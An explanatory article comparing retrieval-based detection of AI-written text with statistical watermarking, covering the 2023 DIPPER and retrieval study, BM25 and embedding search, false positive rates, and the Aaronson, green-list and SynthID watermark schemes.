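# Retrieval-based detection of language model text compared with watermarking

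## Two ways for a provider to recognise its own text

A company that runs a language model (its provider) can use retrieval-based detection or watermarking to check whether a piece of text came from that model. In retrieval-based detection, the provider stores everything the model writes and searches the store for a match. In statistical watermarking, the provider uses a secret key to influence the model's word choices, which leaves a pattern that a test can find but a reader cannot see.

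Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark what their systems generate and make it detectable, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Ordinary labels work poorly for text because they are lost when someone copies the words. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, saw this weakness in every scheme that stores a text's origin in the file around it. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists five groups of techniques: watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging (keeping records of what a model produced) and the detection of AI-generated text. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic began with Claude in August 2026. In October OpenAI added a note to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*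 (2026) extending its marking to text in the EU.

### How a model picks its words

A language model produces one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in English 400 tokens make roughly 300 words. At each step the program takes the user's prompt together with everything it has written so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities, with a formula that Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, give as

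$$p_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(i))}{\sum_{v} \exp(\ell_t(v))}$$

where $\ell_t(i)$ is the score of token $i$ at step $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

Chance enters when the program draws the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" but almost certainly not with "sugary". Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.5 and "grey" 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 spread over less likely words. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 it writes "overcast", between 0.5 and 0.8 it writes "grey", and above 0.8 it writes one of the others. The same prompt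 may therefore produce a different ending on another run, with no loss to the reader.

A developer can restrict sampling to the few most likely tokens, or always take the most likely one, but chat services normally leave some randomness in. How much this randomness can vary the output depends on the text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" only "Mathematica" fits, and most lines of computer code are nearly as constrained, while a children's story leaves thousands of choices open.

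### Storing the text or steering the draw

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that providers use retrieval. The provider saves every output in a database. When someone submits a passage, the provider's software finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold set by the provider. Retrieval does not change what the model writes, and the database includes even text that left the model no room for random choice.

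Finding an exact copy is easy. The difficulty is a paraphrase, a rewriting that keeps the meaning and changes the wording or order, which a person can do by hand or hand over to another model. Whether a search can cope with paraphrase depends a good deal on what the provider stores:

- A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or text. With a cryptographic hash, changing one comma changes the whole code, so a search finds only exact copies.
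- A perceptual hash changes little when the content looks or sounds the same. It suits pictures, video and music, where a cropped or recompressed copy is a different file with much the same content.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A computer compares two embeddings by the angle between them, and two identical texts score 1.

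Krishna and colleagues tested one embedding model on novels that several translators had put into English. Two translators' versions of the same paragraph scored 0.76 for similarity on average, though the wording differed throughout, while two random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. This gap allows a search by meaning to find a rewritten text. The advantage of hashes is privacy. The databases that platforms use to track terrorist and child abuse material hold only hashes, and Srinivasan notes that nobody can rebuild the original content from them. If a provider stores full text, its staff, a court or a thief could read it.

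The second method works while each word is being drawn. The provider replaces the ordinary random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels just as random to the players, but an observer who recorded the moves and knew where in pi they started could later work out that they came from pi. Similarly, someone with the key can check each token of a passage and test whether the words agree with the key more often than chance would allow. Some schemes also tilt the probabilities towards words that the key favours, which strengthens the pattern but may make the writing worse. In both kinds of scheme, each point where several words were plausible adds a little evidence, so a long essay is much easier to recognise than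 a short answer, and a passage of exact facts may carry almost no pattern.

### Detectors that guess from style

Much of what the public knows as "AI detection" relies on classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, rather than on watermarking or retrieval. Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero train classifiers on many examples of human and machine writing, so that they learn which habits of phrasing are more common in one than in the other. Anthropic, for example, mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly". Classifiers need no help from the provider and can be tried on text from any model. Ghosal and colleagues call them post-hoc detectors, and call watermarking and retrieval "prepared" detectors because the provider has to act when the model writes the text.

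The independence has a price. A classifier can be only as good as the difference between human and machine writing, and Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 a ceiling on its performance, which Ghosal and colleagues reproduce:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *TV* measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 when they are statistically identical to 1 when they never overlap. With a *TV* of 0.2, no classifier can have an AUROC above 0.68. Longer passages are easier to classify because small differences accumulate, and recent classifiers work well on many kinds of text despite this limit. But in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that these classifiers come with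 no guarantee about how often they will wrongly flag human writing, and that earlier ones wrongly flagged non-native English speakers much more often than native speakers. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

Krishna and colleagues argue that retrieval avoids the limit on detecting humanlike text, because searching stored outputs works just as well however human the writing seems. A watermark avoids the limit by adding a difference from human writing that would not otherwise be there.

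### Detection rates and false positives

All these detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. The detection rate is the share of model-written texts that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

For this reason, a detection rate is meaningful only alongside a false positive rate. A program that flagged every text would have a detection rate of 100%. Krishna and colleagues ran DetectGPT, a style-based detector from 2023, on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It caught 67% of them at a false positive rate of 20%. If a school had 1,000 essays, 100 written by GPT-3.5 and 900 by students, the detector would flag 67 of GPT-3.5's essays and 180 of the students' at those rates, so nearly three in four accusations would be false. When Krishna and colleagues held the false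 positive rate to 1%, the detection rate fell to 1% or less. The detector would then flag nine of the students' essays and at most one of GPT-3.5's.

A usable accuracy figure includes both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and preferably the length and type of text. In OpenAI's published tests of its text watermark, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

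Even then, the false positive rate on real text may differ from the target. Dao and colleagues took the detector for SynthID, the Google watermark that Anthropic adapted for Claude, and set its threshold to flag 1% of unwatermarked web text. The rate held on other web text of the same kind, but the detector flagged over a third of unwatermarked Python files, averaged across keys. Dao and colleagues could not examine the detectors that Google and Anthropic run, so the deployed rates may differ, but the results show that a threshold set on one kind of text can fail on another. Retrieval has a similar problem, because the more outputs a provider stores, the more likely it is that something a person wrote resembles one of them.

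### What neither method covers

Each provider can recognise only its own model's text. Anthropic's key cannot identify text from Gemini, and an output database at OpenAI would not include text from Claude. Someone with an essay of unknown origin would have to ask each provider separately, and if none recognised it, the essay might still come from a model whose provider they had not thought to ask. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, but Nemecek and colleagues found that those that watermark each use their own scheme and keys, with no shared place to check.

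Both methods also depend on the provider's cooperation when the text is generated, because nobody can add a watermark to text already in circulation or search for outputs the provider never saved. Srinivasan asks who would keep the service running if the provider closed down, since its old text would still be in circulation.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the largest gap for both methods. The developer never receives their outputs, so it has nothing to store. A watermark in the accompanying software is little better, because a user can remove it by deleting a few lines of code. Watermarks built into the parameters themselves, such as GaussMark, which Dao and colleagues tested, are harder to disable, but they help only if the developer chooses to include them. Open-weight models also make text from other models harder to detect. Krishna and colleagues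 expect a careful evader to paraphrase with a private model, because a paraphrase from a watermarked service would carry that service's watermark.

### Four questions for each case

The first test of either system is whether it still works after the text is rewritten. Paraphrase replaces the tokens that carry a watermark but preserves the meaning that an embedding search relies on. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The main argument for retrieval is that it can still recognise paraphrased text. Its weakness is scale, because a database of many millions of outputs will contain many texts that mean nearly the same thing.

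A provider that uses a watermark must keep essentially a key, while one that uses retrieval must keep some record of every output. Retention (how long a provider keeps users' prompts and the model's outputs) is therefore part of a retrieval detector's design, since a deleted output can no longer be matched. Srinivasan gave several reasons for doubting that retrieval would ever be practical, and ranked the loss of users' privacy as perhaps the most important. Watermarks also raise privacy questions, because a provider that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text to its source, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test would reveal this. Anthropic says that its watermark does not identify users.

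A detection error can mislead the person who relied on the check or harm a writer whose text is wrongly flagged. The two methods can also fail differently on the same essay. If a student asks Claude to correct only an essay's punctuation, nearly all the words in the result are the student's, and Anthropic expects them to carry little or no watermark. A database of outputs would contain the whole corrected essay, so a search would return an almost perfect match for text the student wrote.

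Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict who can use their detectors. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is in private preview for bodies such as regulators, the police, news media, researchers and educational organisations, along with some companies checking their own output. OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case. A technical reason for restricting access is that anyone with free use of a detector can keep submitting paraphrases of a text until one passes. But Nemecek and colleagues observe that, when detectors are closed, a person whose writing a provider wrongly attributes to its model can contest the finding only through that provider's tools.

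## The 2023 retrieval detector

Krishna and colleagues developed their retrieval detector while looking for ways to defeat other detectors. They had trained a model called DIPPER to paraphrase whole paragraphs. After one pass through it, a large share of the text from three language models evaded every detector they tried, including watermark detectors. To defend against such rewriting, they proposed that a provider search its own past outputs. They presented both the attack and the defence at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023.

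DIPPER produced the rewritten text in all the retrieval tests. It has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels. Users choose how much of the vocabulary to change and how much to reorder the content, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A vocabulary setting of 20 changes roughly a fifth of the words, and the heaviest rewrites in the tests used 60 for both settings. Because retrieval depends on rewrites preserving the meaning, the team paid three English teachers or editors to compare 60 rewrites with their originals. The raters judged about 81% of the rewrites nearly or approximately equivalent, but only 70% at the vocabulary setting of 60.

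### From a stored output to a verdict

The detector works in four steps:

1. Whenever the model answers a prompt, the provider's software runs the output through an encoder, a program that turns a text of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length, and saves the result.
2. When someone submits a candidate text, the software runs it through the same encoder.
3. The software compares the candidate's list with every list in the database and keeps the highest similarity it finds.
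4. If that similarity is above the provider's threshold, the software reports a match.

In symbols, $\mathbf{y}'$ is the candidate's list, $\mathbf{y}_1$ to $\mathbf{y}_N$ are the stored lists and $T$ is the threshold:

$$\text{score} = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}, \qquad \text{match if score} > T$$

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the division removes the effect of how large the numbers in each list are. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

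An unedited output always matches its stored copy and scores 1, however many other texts the provider has stored. A paraphrase scores lower, so the provider has to lower the threshold $T$ to catch heavier rewrites, which also produces more false positives.

A provider with billions of entries would probably use a program such as FAISS, which finds the nearest entries approximately and skips most of the comparisons. Krishna and colleagues compared the candidate with every entry, so their results do not include the errors that approximate search would add.

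### Matching by meaning and matching by words

The team tried two ways of measuring similarity. One was P-SP, the embedding model used in the comparison of translated novels described earlier. P-SP looks up a list of numbers for each piece of a word and averages these lists over the passage. Its developers trained it on a large collection of paraphrases so that passages with the same meaning have similar averages. Averaging ignores order, so moving sentences around hardly changes the result.

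The other was BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It adds up the words that a query shares with a stored text and gives rare words much more weight. In its usual form the score of a stored text $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q} \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{w}\,(k+1)}{f_{w}+k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{d}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored texts, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, $f_w$ the number of times $w$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ the length of $d$, and $\bar{d}$ the average length. The logarithm gives rarer words more weight. In a database of 15 million texts, a word that occurs in 14.9 million of them gets a weight of about 0.007, and one that occurs in 1,500 gets about 9.2. The fraction on the right makes each additional use of a word count for less, and it keeps long texts from scoring higher merely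 because they contain more words. The constants $k$ and $b$ control the strength of these two effects.

A BM25 score has no fixed upper limit and depends on the length of the query, so one threshold could not serve for all candidates. Krishna and colleagues therefore used BM25 only to find the best-matching stored text. They then compared the candidate with that text using the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both, and ranges from 0 to 1. A word's rarity affects which stored text is chosen, but every word counts equally in the final score.

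### An example with one sentence

The sentences below are shortened from one of DIPPER's real rewrites, about a British warship. Suppose that the database contains two outputs:

- "Most of the damage HMS New Zealand sustained was from shrapnel and splinters."
- "The repairs to the ship were finished by the end of June."

Someone submits the paraphrase "The majority of damage to HMS New Zealand was caused by shrapnel and fragments." It shares "the", "of", "to" and "by" with the sentence about repairs, but these words are so common that BM25 gives them almost no weight. It shares "HMS", "Zealand", "shrapnel" and "damage" with the other sentence, so BM25 picks that one. The stored sentence has 13 words and the paraphrase has 14, with nine in common, so the F1 score is 18/27, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, the software would report a match.

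A person who has never used the model might write "Shrapnel and splinters did most of the damage to HMS New Zealand." Ten of these 12 words are in the stored sentence, so the score is 20/25, or 0.80. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag this sentence. There are too few ways to state a known fact in one sentence, so two people writing independently need a longer passage for their wording to differ enough.

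### Why word matching usually did better

For the first tests, the team collected 3,000 how and why questions from a Reddit forum, such as "Why are almost all boats painted white?", and had three language models each answer them in about 300 tokens. In a separate task, the models continued Wikipedia articles from their first two sentences. The team set the threshold so that 1% of human-written answers or continuations would score above it. The table gives the share of the most heavily rewritten outputs that retrieval still caught.

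| Text and database | BM25 | P-SP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL answers, 3,000 stored outputs | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT2-XL answers, 9,000 stored outputs from three models | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 answers, 3,000 stored outputs | 96.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Wikipedia continuations, 3,000 stored outputs | 37.4% | 49.5% |

BM25 clearly outperformed P-SP on the answers, probably because the human texts in the test answered the same questions as the stored outputs. Two independent explanations of why boats are white mean much the same thing, so their embeddings are close. P-SP therefore needs a high threshold to keep false positives at 1%, and many heavy paraphrases fall below it. Independent writers differ more in their words than in their meaning, while DIPPER leaves enough words in place for BM25 to find a match. When the other two models' answers were added to the database, giving it three answers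 to every question, P-SP lost 12 points and BM25 less than three, which fits this explanation. Krishna and colleagues note that the best search systems combine matching by words and by meaning.

The last row of the table shows by far the lowest detection rates, and it comes from GPT-3.5, the strongest of the three models. Even with only 3,000 outputs to search, retrieval missed more than half of the heavily rewritten GPT-3.5 continuations, whichever measure the team used. Memorised text may explain some of this. The forum questions were written after the models' training data ended, but the Wikipedia articles were not. Only 30 of the 3,000 human texts may score above the threshold, so if GPT-3.5 had reproduced a few dozen article passages almost word for word, the original passages alone would have pushed the threshold above the scores of most paraphrases. The better-known figure from the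 paper's abstract, 80% to 97% of paraphrases caught, comes from another experiment with a different model.

### The test on 15 million outputs

To keep the false positive rate at 1%, a provider has to raise the similarity threshold as its database grows, so the detector misses more paraphrases.

Krishna and colleagues took model-written text from the training data for RankGen, a model that some of them had built earlier to judge how well a passage continues a prompt. A version of T5-XXL, a Google language model, had written 15 million passages in the style of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older works, and 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. The team discarded passages under 50 tokens, paraphrased 2,000 with DIPPER, and measured how many of the paraphrases BM25 could still trace to their originals as the database grew from 1 million to 15 million passages.

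At a false positive rate of 1%, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on the Project Gutenberg text and from 90.0% to 80.4% on the Wikipedia text. Encyclopedia articles probably resemble each other more than passages of fiction do because they follow set patterns and return to the same subjects.

These curves stop at 15 million entries, the size of the largest database Krishna and colleagues tested, so whether the team's optimism about them is justified depends on how they continue. In 2023 the team estimated that ChatGPT received about 2 billion visits a month, 133 times the number of entries in that database. Between 1 and 15 million entries, the Wikipedia rate fell by about eight points for each tenfold increase. If the trends continued, it would be near 63% after a month of ChatGPT's 2023 traffic, while the Project Gutenberg rate would still be above 95%. This extrapolation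 from two points is crude, and a better search program might do much better than BM25, which the team had not tuned for the task. But it suggests that the kind of text matters more than the size of the database.

Krishna and colleagues set the test's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, which they think is probably too high for real use, and a stricter threshold would catch fewer paraphrases. DIPPER also rewrote each text only once. Krishna and colleagues expected repeated rewriting to drift too far from the original meaning to be useful, but Ghosal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which five successive rewrites cut retrieval accuracy by 75%.

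Text length affected detection more than the number of stored outputs did. To measure the effect of length, the team shortened the rewritten texts to their opening words and searched 2 million stored outputs with BM25. At 20 tokens, retrieval caught fewer than 25% of them. The rate then rose quickly and began to level off at about 50 tokens, or three or four sentences. Retrieval therefore offers little help with short rewritten texts such as social media posts or product reviews. Even an exact match is weak evidence when the text is very short, because a person could easily have written the same words.

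### The argument that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on detector performance, which implies that the best possible detector becomes no better than chance as models come to write like people. Krishna and colleagues reply that the proof does not cover detection by corpus search.

The reply works because the proof is about a detector that has only the text to go on. If a person and a model were equally likely to write every possible passage, such a detector could not tell which of them wrote a given one. An output database also records that the model produced the passage on a certain day.

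The record is useful only if a person is also unlikely to produce the same text by chance, which again depends on the text's length, not on how well the model writes. Suppose a writer had two equally good choices at every token. There would be about a million possible passages of 20 tokens, so a person could well repeat one of 15 million stored outputs without having seen it. There would be about 10<sup>90</sup> possible passages of 300 tokens, so a chance match would be practically impossible.

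The argument is complete for exact copies but weaker for paraphrases. Once the provider accepts close matches, it has to consider how close a person's own writing is likely to come to something in the store, which depends on how humanlike the model is. If a model answers a common question as a well-informed person would, that person's answer will be similar to the stored one. The poor result on GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations may be an early example. So although retrieval escapes the theorem, better writing by models could still make it harder to find a threshold that separates paraphrases from independent work.

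### A threshold without a formula

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, call watermarking the only technique for tracing text that offers a guarantee on false positives. The provider chooses the random key, so it can calculate how often a text written without the key would pass the test. The guarantee rests on assumptions about the text, as Dao and colleagues' results with Python files showed. Krishna and colleagues concede that they have no such guarantee. They know of no formula for the error rates based on the threshold and the length of a text, and they expect a provider to measure the rates on its own database, with its own search program and the kind of text that people submit.

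The difficulty is that the false positive rate depends on what other people have asked the model. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the problem. Suppose that a human-written text has the same small chance $p$ of scoring above the threshold against each of $N$ stored outputs, independently. The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

For a false positive rate of 1% with 15 million outputs, $p$ must be about 1 in 1.5 billion. If the provider kept that threshold while its database grew to 2 billion outputs, the rate would rise to about 74%. The true increase would be smaller, because stored outputs cluster around popular subjects, and a person's text about an obscure village might not closely resemble any of them. Because of this unevenness, the formula cannot replace measurement, and a provider would need to know how densely its outputs cover each subject. Krishna and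 colleagues suggest that a formal result might come from the density of the database in embedding space, but leave this to future work.

In practice a provider would have to keep testing the detector on text known to be human-written, and adjust the threshold as the store fills up. In the paper's small check of this kind, thresholds set on a random half of the human-written texts gave false positive rates between 0.8% and 1.2% on the other half. Both halves were the same kind of writing, however, and a teacher's essays may be quite unlike the texts the provider used to set its threshold.

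### Ideas for a real service

Krishna and colleagues propose letting users of the detector limit the search to the period in which the text was probably written. A teacher could search only outputs from the weeks between setting an essay and collecting it. With 2 billion outputs a month, a one-week window would still contain over 450 million, about 30 times the largest database in the tests. The limit also helps only if the user has a good idea of the date, which a journalist with an anonymous document may not.

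They also suggest better search programs. One approach uses a quick method such as BM25 to pick out the most promising entries, then reranks them with a slower, more accurate program. Another trains the embedding model for this task, using pairs of outputs and their paraphrases as examples of matches, and pairs of model-written and human-written answers to the same prompt as examples of non-matches. Such training would address the weakness that hurt P-SP's performance on the forum questions. Speed matters at this scale, though. A single search of 15 million outputs took one second on a 14-core processor, from which the team estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's output would take 130 seconds on the same machine. They noted that a provider could divide the work among many machines, and estimated that the outputs would need only 5 terabytes of storage a month.

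A third proposal is to search each prompt together with its output. Someone who knows that short texts are hard to match could ask for an essay a sentence or two at a time, pasting what the model has written so far into each new prompt. A database of outputs alone would hold only fragments, but if prompts are included, the last entry contains the whole essay and can be matched. The drawback is that prompts also contain users' own writing. If a student pasted in her own essay and asked for comments, the essay would be in the searchable database even if the model never repeated a line of it.

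A large database may contain many texts that mean nearly the same thing, especially on popular subjects. Krishna and colleagues call these "semantic collisions" and give reasons to think they will be rarer than critics might expect. Longer texts have many more ways to differ. The detector also compares a candidate with only the single closest output, rather than adding up its resemblances to several. A person's essay on a common topic may share one point with one stored output and another point with a second, without closely resembling either as a whole.

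Only a much larger test could settle how often collisions happen, and the team could not run one. A billion ChatGPT outputs would have cost $1 million, at about a tenth of a cent for each 500-word response, and OpenAI's rate limits would have made collecting them very slow. The team concluded that only a provider, with its private database, could run such a test. No test published since then appears to have used more than 15 million outputs.

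Some later work has instead tried to use retrieval without a provider's help. *SEFD* (2024) describes a system that gives each text, as it arrives, one score for how machine-written it looks to an ordinary detector and another for how similar it is to texts already in a pool. The system treats a text that looks machine-written but resembles nothing in the pool as a new original, and can match later paraphrases against it. The method assumes that a paraphrase always arrives after its original. This is always true for a provider, which saves each output as soon as the model writes it. It often won't be true for a school or a website, because a student who rewrites ChatGPT's essay has no reason to hand in the first version too.

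### Search tools at AI companies

AI companies have used this kind of search on images and video. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it described a "reverse video search" tool that would help its own investigators judge whether a clip came from Sora. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) also included plans to research search by embedding. In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company promised only "internal detection tools" for video and audio. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* that it could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy" using internal image and audio search, and that these tools built on systems that had already worked for ChatGPT's images and the first version of Sora.

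OpenAI did not publish a detection rate or a false positive rate for any of these tools, so outsiders cannot tell what "high accuracy" means. Detection is probably easier for video than for text. People who repost a clip usually crop it, compress it or add a caption, which leaves most of each frame intact, while someone who paraphrases an essay may leave few sentences unchanged.

OpenAI stopped offering Sora on 26 April 2026. Videos made with it are still in circulation, and tracing them depends on whether the company has kept the stored copies and still runs the search tools. Srinivasan's worry about providers that close down also applies when a healthy company withdraws a product.

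No provider appears to let people check a passage of text by searching stored outputs. Anthropic identifies Claude's writing with a watermark. For images and audio, OpenAI combines signed metadata with Google's SynthID watermark and lets the public check files. For text, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) also describes a watermark. Neither company mentions searching stored outputs for this purpose. Krishna and colleagues had expected providers to find retrieval attractive, partly because many already kept outputs for a time to monitor abuse. Providers may be reluctant partly because of how the public would react. Han and Hashimoto report that Anthropic's watermark led to accusations of surveillance, although it identifies no user. A searchable store of everyone's conversations would be harder to defend than a watermark.

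By relying on watermarks, the companies give up good evidence that a model did *not* write something, which only a database can provide. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Content provenance* that it may have generated a file even when the checker finds nothing, because someone may have removed the metadata or damaged the watermark. A provider with a complete record of its outputs could be much more definite about unedited text, since anything its model had written would exactly match the stored copy. Krishna and colleagues thought this might help a company prove its innocence in a lawsuit over harmful text, and Ghosal and colleagues also saw a use for retrieval in court, where the parties might ask for access to the database. But once a provider has deleted some of its outputs, the absence of a match may mean only that the copy is gone.

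## Statistical watermarks from the first schemes to Claude and ChatGPT

The text watermarks that AI companies now use descend from three designs. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, devised the earliest in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He recounts its history in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026). Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the green-list scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, in *Nature* in 2024.

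All three use a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and some other input, here the last few tokens of the text, and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation and get the same numbers. The designs differ in how those numbers affect the choice of the next token.

### Aaronson's scheme

Aaronson's method, now usually known as Gumbel-max sampling, leaves the model's probabilities alone and uses the key to make the random draw. For every token $i$ that could come next, the program computes a keyed number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. It then writes the token with the largest value of

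$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$. Numbers between 0 and 1 shrink when raised to a high power, so an unlikely token needs a keyed number very close to 1 to win. In the earlier example about the cold weather, suppose that "windy" takes all of the remaining 0.2 and that the key produces these numbers:

| Word | Probability $p$ | Keyed number $r$ | $r^{1/p}$ |
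|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

The program writes "grey". After a different few words the keyed numbers would be different, and "overcast" might win.

Over many contexts, "grey" is still chosen 30% of the time. Choosing the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is the same as choosing the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$, which behaves like the wait for a bus that arrives at random, on average $p_i$ times a minute. If several bus lines serve a stop, the chance that the next bus belongs to a given line is that line's share of all the buses. The probabilities add up to 1, so that share is $p_i$.

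A detector sees only the finished text. It has no access to the prompt, so it cannot work out what the probabilities were. When a reader of Aaronson's blog raised this difficulty, Aaronson replied that solving it was the main technical contribution of his scheme. The keyed numbers depend only on the key and the nearby words, so the detector can recompute the number $r_t$ of each token in the text. Tokens that won their draw tend to have high numbers, and the detector adds up

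$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} -\ln(1-r_t)$$

In text written without the key, each token adds 1 to the score on average. If the watermarked model chose a token that had a probability of $1/n$, the average is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, which is 1.5 for a probability of a half and about 2.9 for a tenth. A token that was certain to come next adds 1 on average, as in unwatermarked text, and so gives no evidence. The total for unwatermarked text follows a Gamma distribution, from which the provider can calculate how often a given score would arise by chance.

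The scheme's main weakness is repetition. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) point out in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that the same prompt produces the same answer each time, because the key and the preceding words determine every choice. TextSeal, a variant that Dao and colleagues tested, switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, extends the idea to several hidden sets of keys. Mistral's detector found 91% to 95% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

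### The green-list scheme

The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the odds. Before each token, the program uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random. A share $\gamma$ of the tokens goes on a green list and the rest on a red list. The program then adds a constant $\delta$ to the raw score of every green token, so the formula for the probabilities becomes

$$p'(i) = \frac{\exp(\ell_i + \delta\, g_i)}{\sum_{v} \exp(\ell_v + \delta\, g_v)}$$

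where $g_i$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. With $\delta = 2$, the weight of each green token goes up about 7.4 times. If "grey" were green and the other two words red, its probability would rise from 30% to 76%. But the boost makes little difference where the model is nearly certain. If "Mathematica" had a probability of 99.9% and fell on the red list, it would keep a probability of about 99.3%, even if every alternative were green.

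To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. A person who knows nothing about the lists will hit green about $\gamma$ of the time. For $g$ green tokens out of $T$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.25. Chance alone would give 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{37.5}$, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 75, a surplus of 25, then $z$ is 25/6.1, or just above 4. By the usual bell-curve approximation, a text written without the key would score above 4 about once in 30,000 times.

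The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence. A phrase that recurs ten times gives the same result ten times, and if it happens to be green, the surplus grows without any new evidence. Dao and colleagues therefore counted each combination of preceding token and chosen token only once. They also replaced the bell curve with the exact binomial probability.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

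SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. In principle, it draws a large number of candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. For each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1, called a *g*-value, for every token in the vocabulary. Candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher *g*-value advances, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token in the text.

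With 30 rounds the tournament would need over a billion entrants, so the software calculates the effect of each round directly. If $G$ is the total probability of all the tokens with a *g*-value of 1, a round changes the probability of token $x$ to

$$p'(x) = p(x)\,[\,1 + g(x) - G\,]$$

If "grey" has a *g*-value of 1 in the first round and "overcast" and "windy" have 0, then $G$ is 0.3. The probability of "grey" rises from 0.30 to 0.51, while "overcast" falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and "windy" from 0.20 to 0.14. The next round starts from these probabilities.

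Over many different contexts, $g(x)$ and $G$ both average one half, so the bracket in the formula averages 1 and every word keeps its original probability on average. If one word is certain, $G$ equals that word's *g*-value, so the bracket is exactly 1 and the key has no influence.

The simplest detector averages the *g*-values over all rounds and tokens. Text written without the key should average about one half, and watermarked text somewhat more. In practice, according to Dao and colleagues, Google's researchers relied mainly on a "Bayesian" detector, which learns from examples how to weigh the values. There is no formula for the distribution of its scores on unwatermarked text, so the operator has to set the threshold by running the detector on a sample of such text. The high error rate on Python files came from a Bayesian detector whose threshold was set on web text.

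### Whether a watermark changes the writing

Aaronson's scheme and the paired tournament preserve each token's probability when averaged over all possible keys. The green-list scheme changes these probabilities because it favours green tokens whenever more than one token is plausible. DeepMind's paper also describes tournaments with three or more candidates in each match, which produce a stronger signal but change the probabilities.

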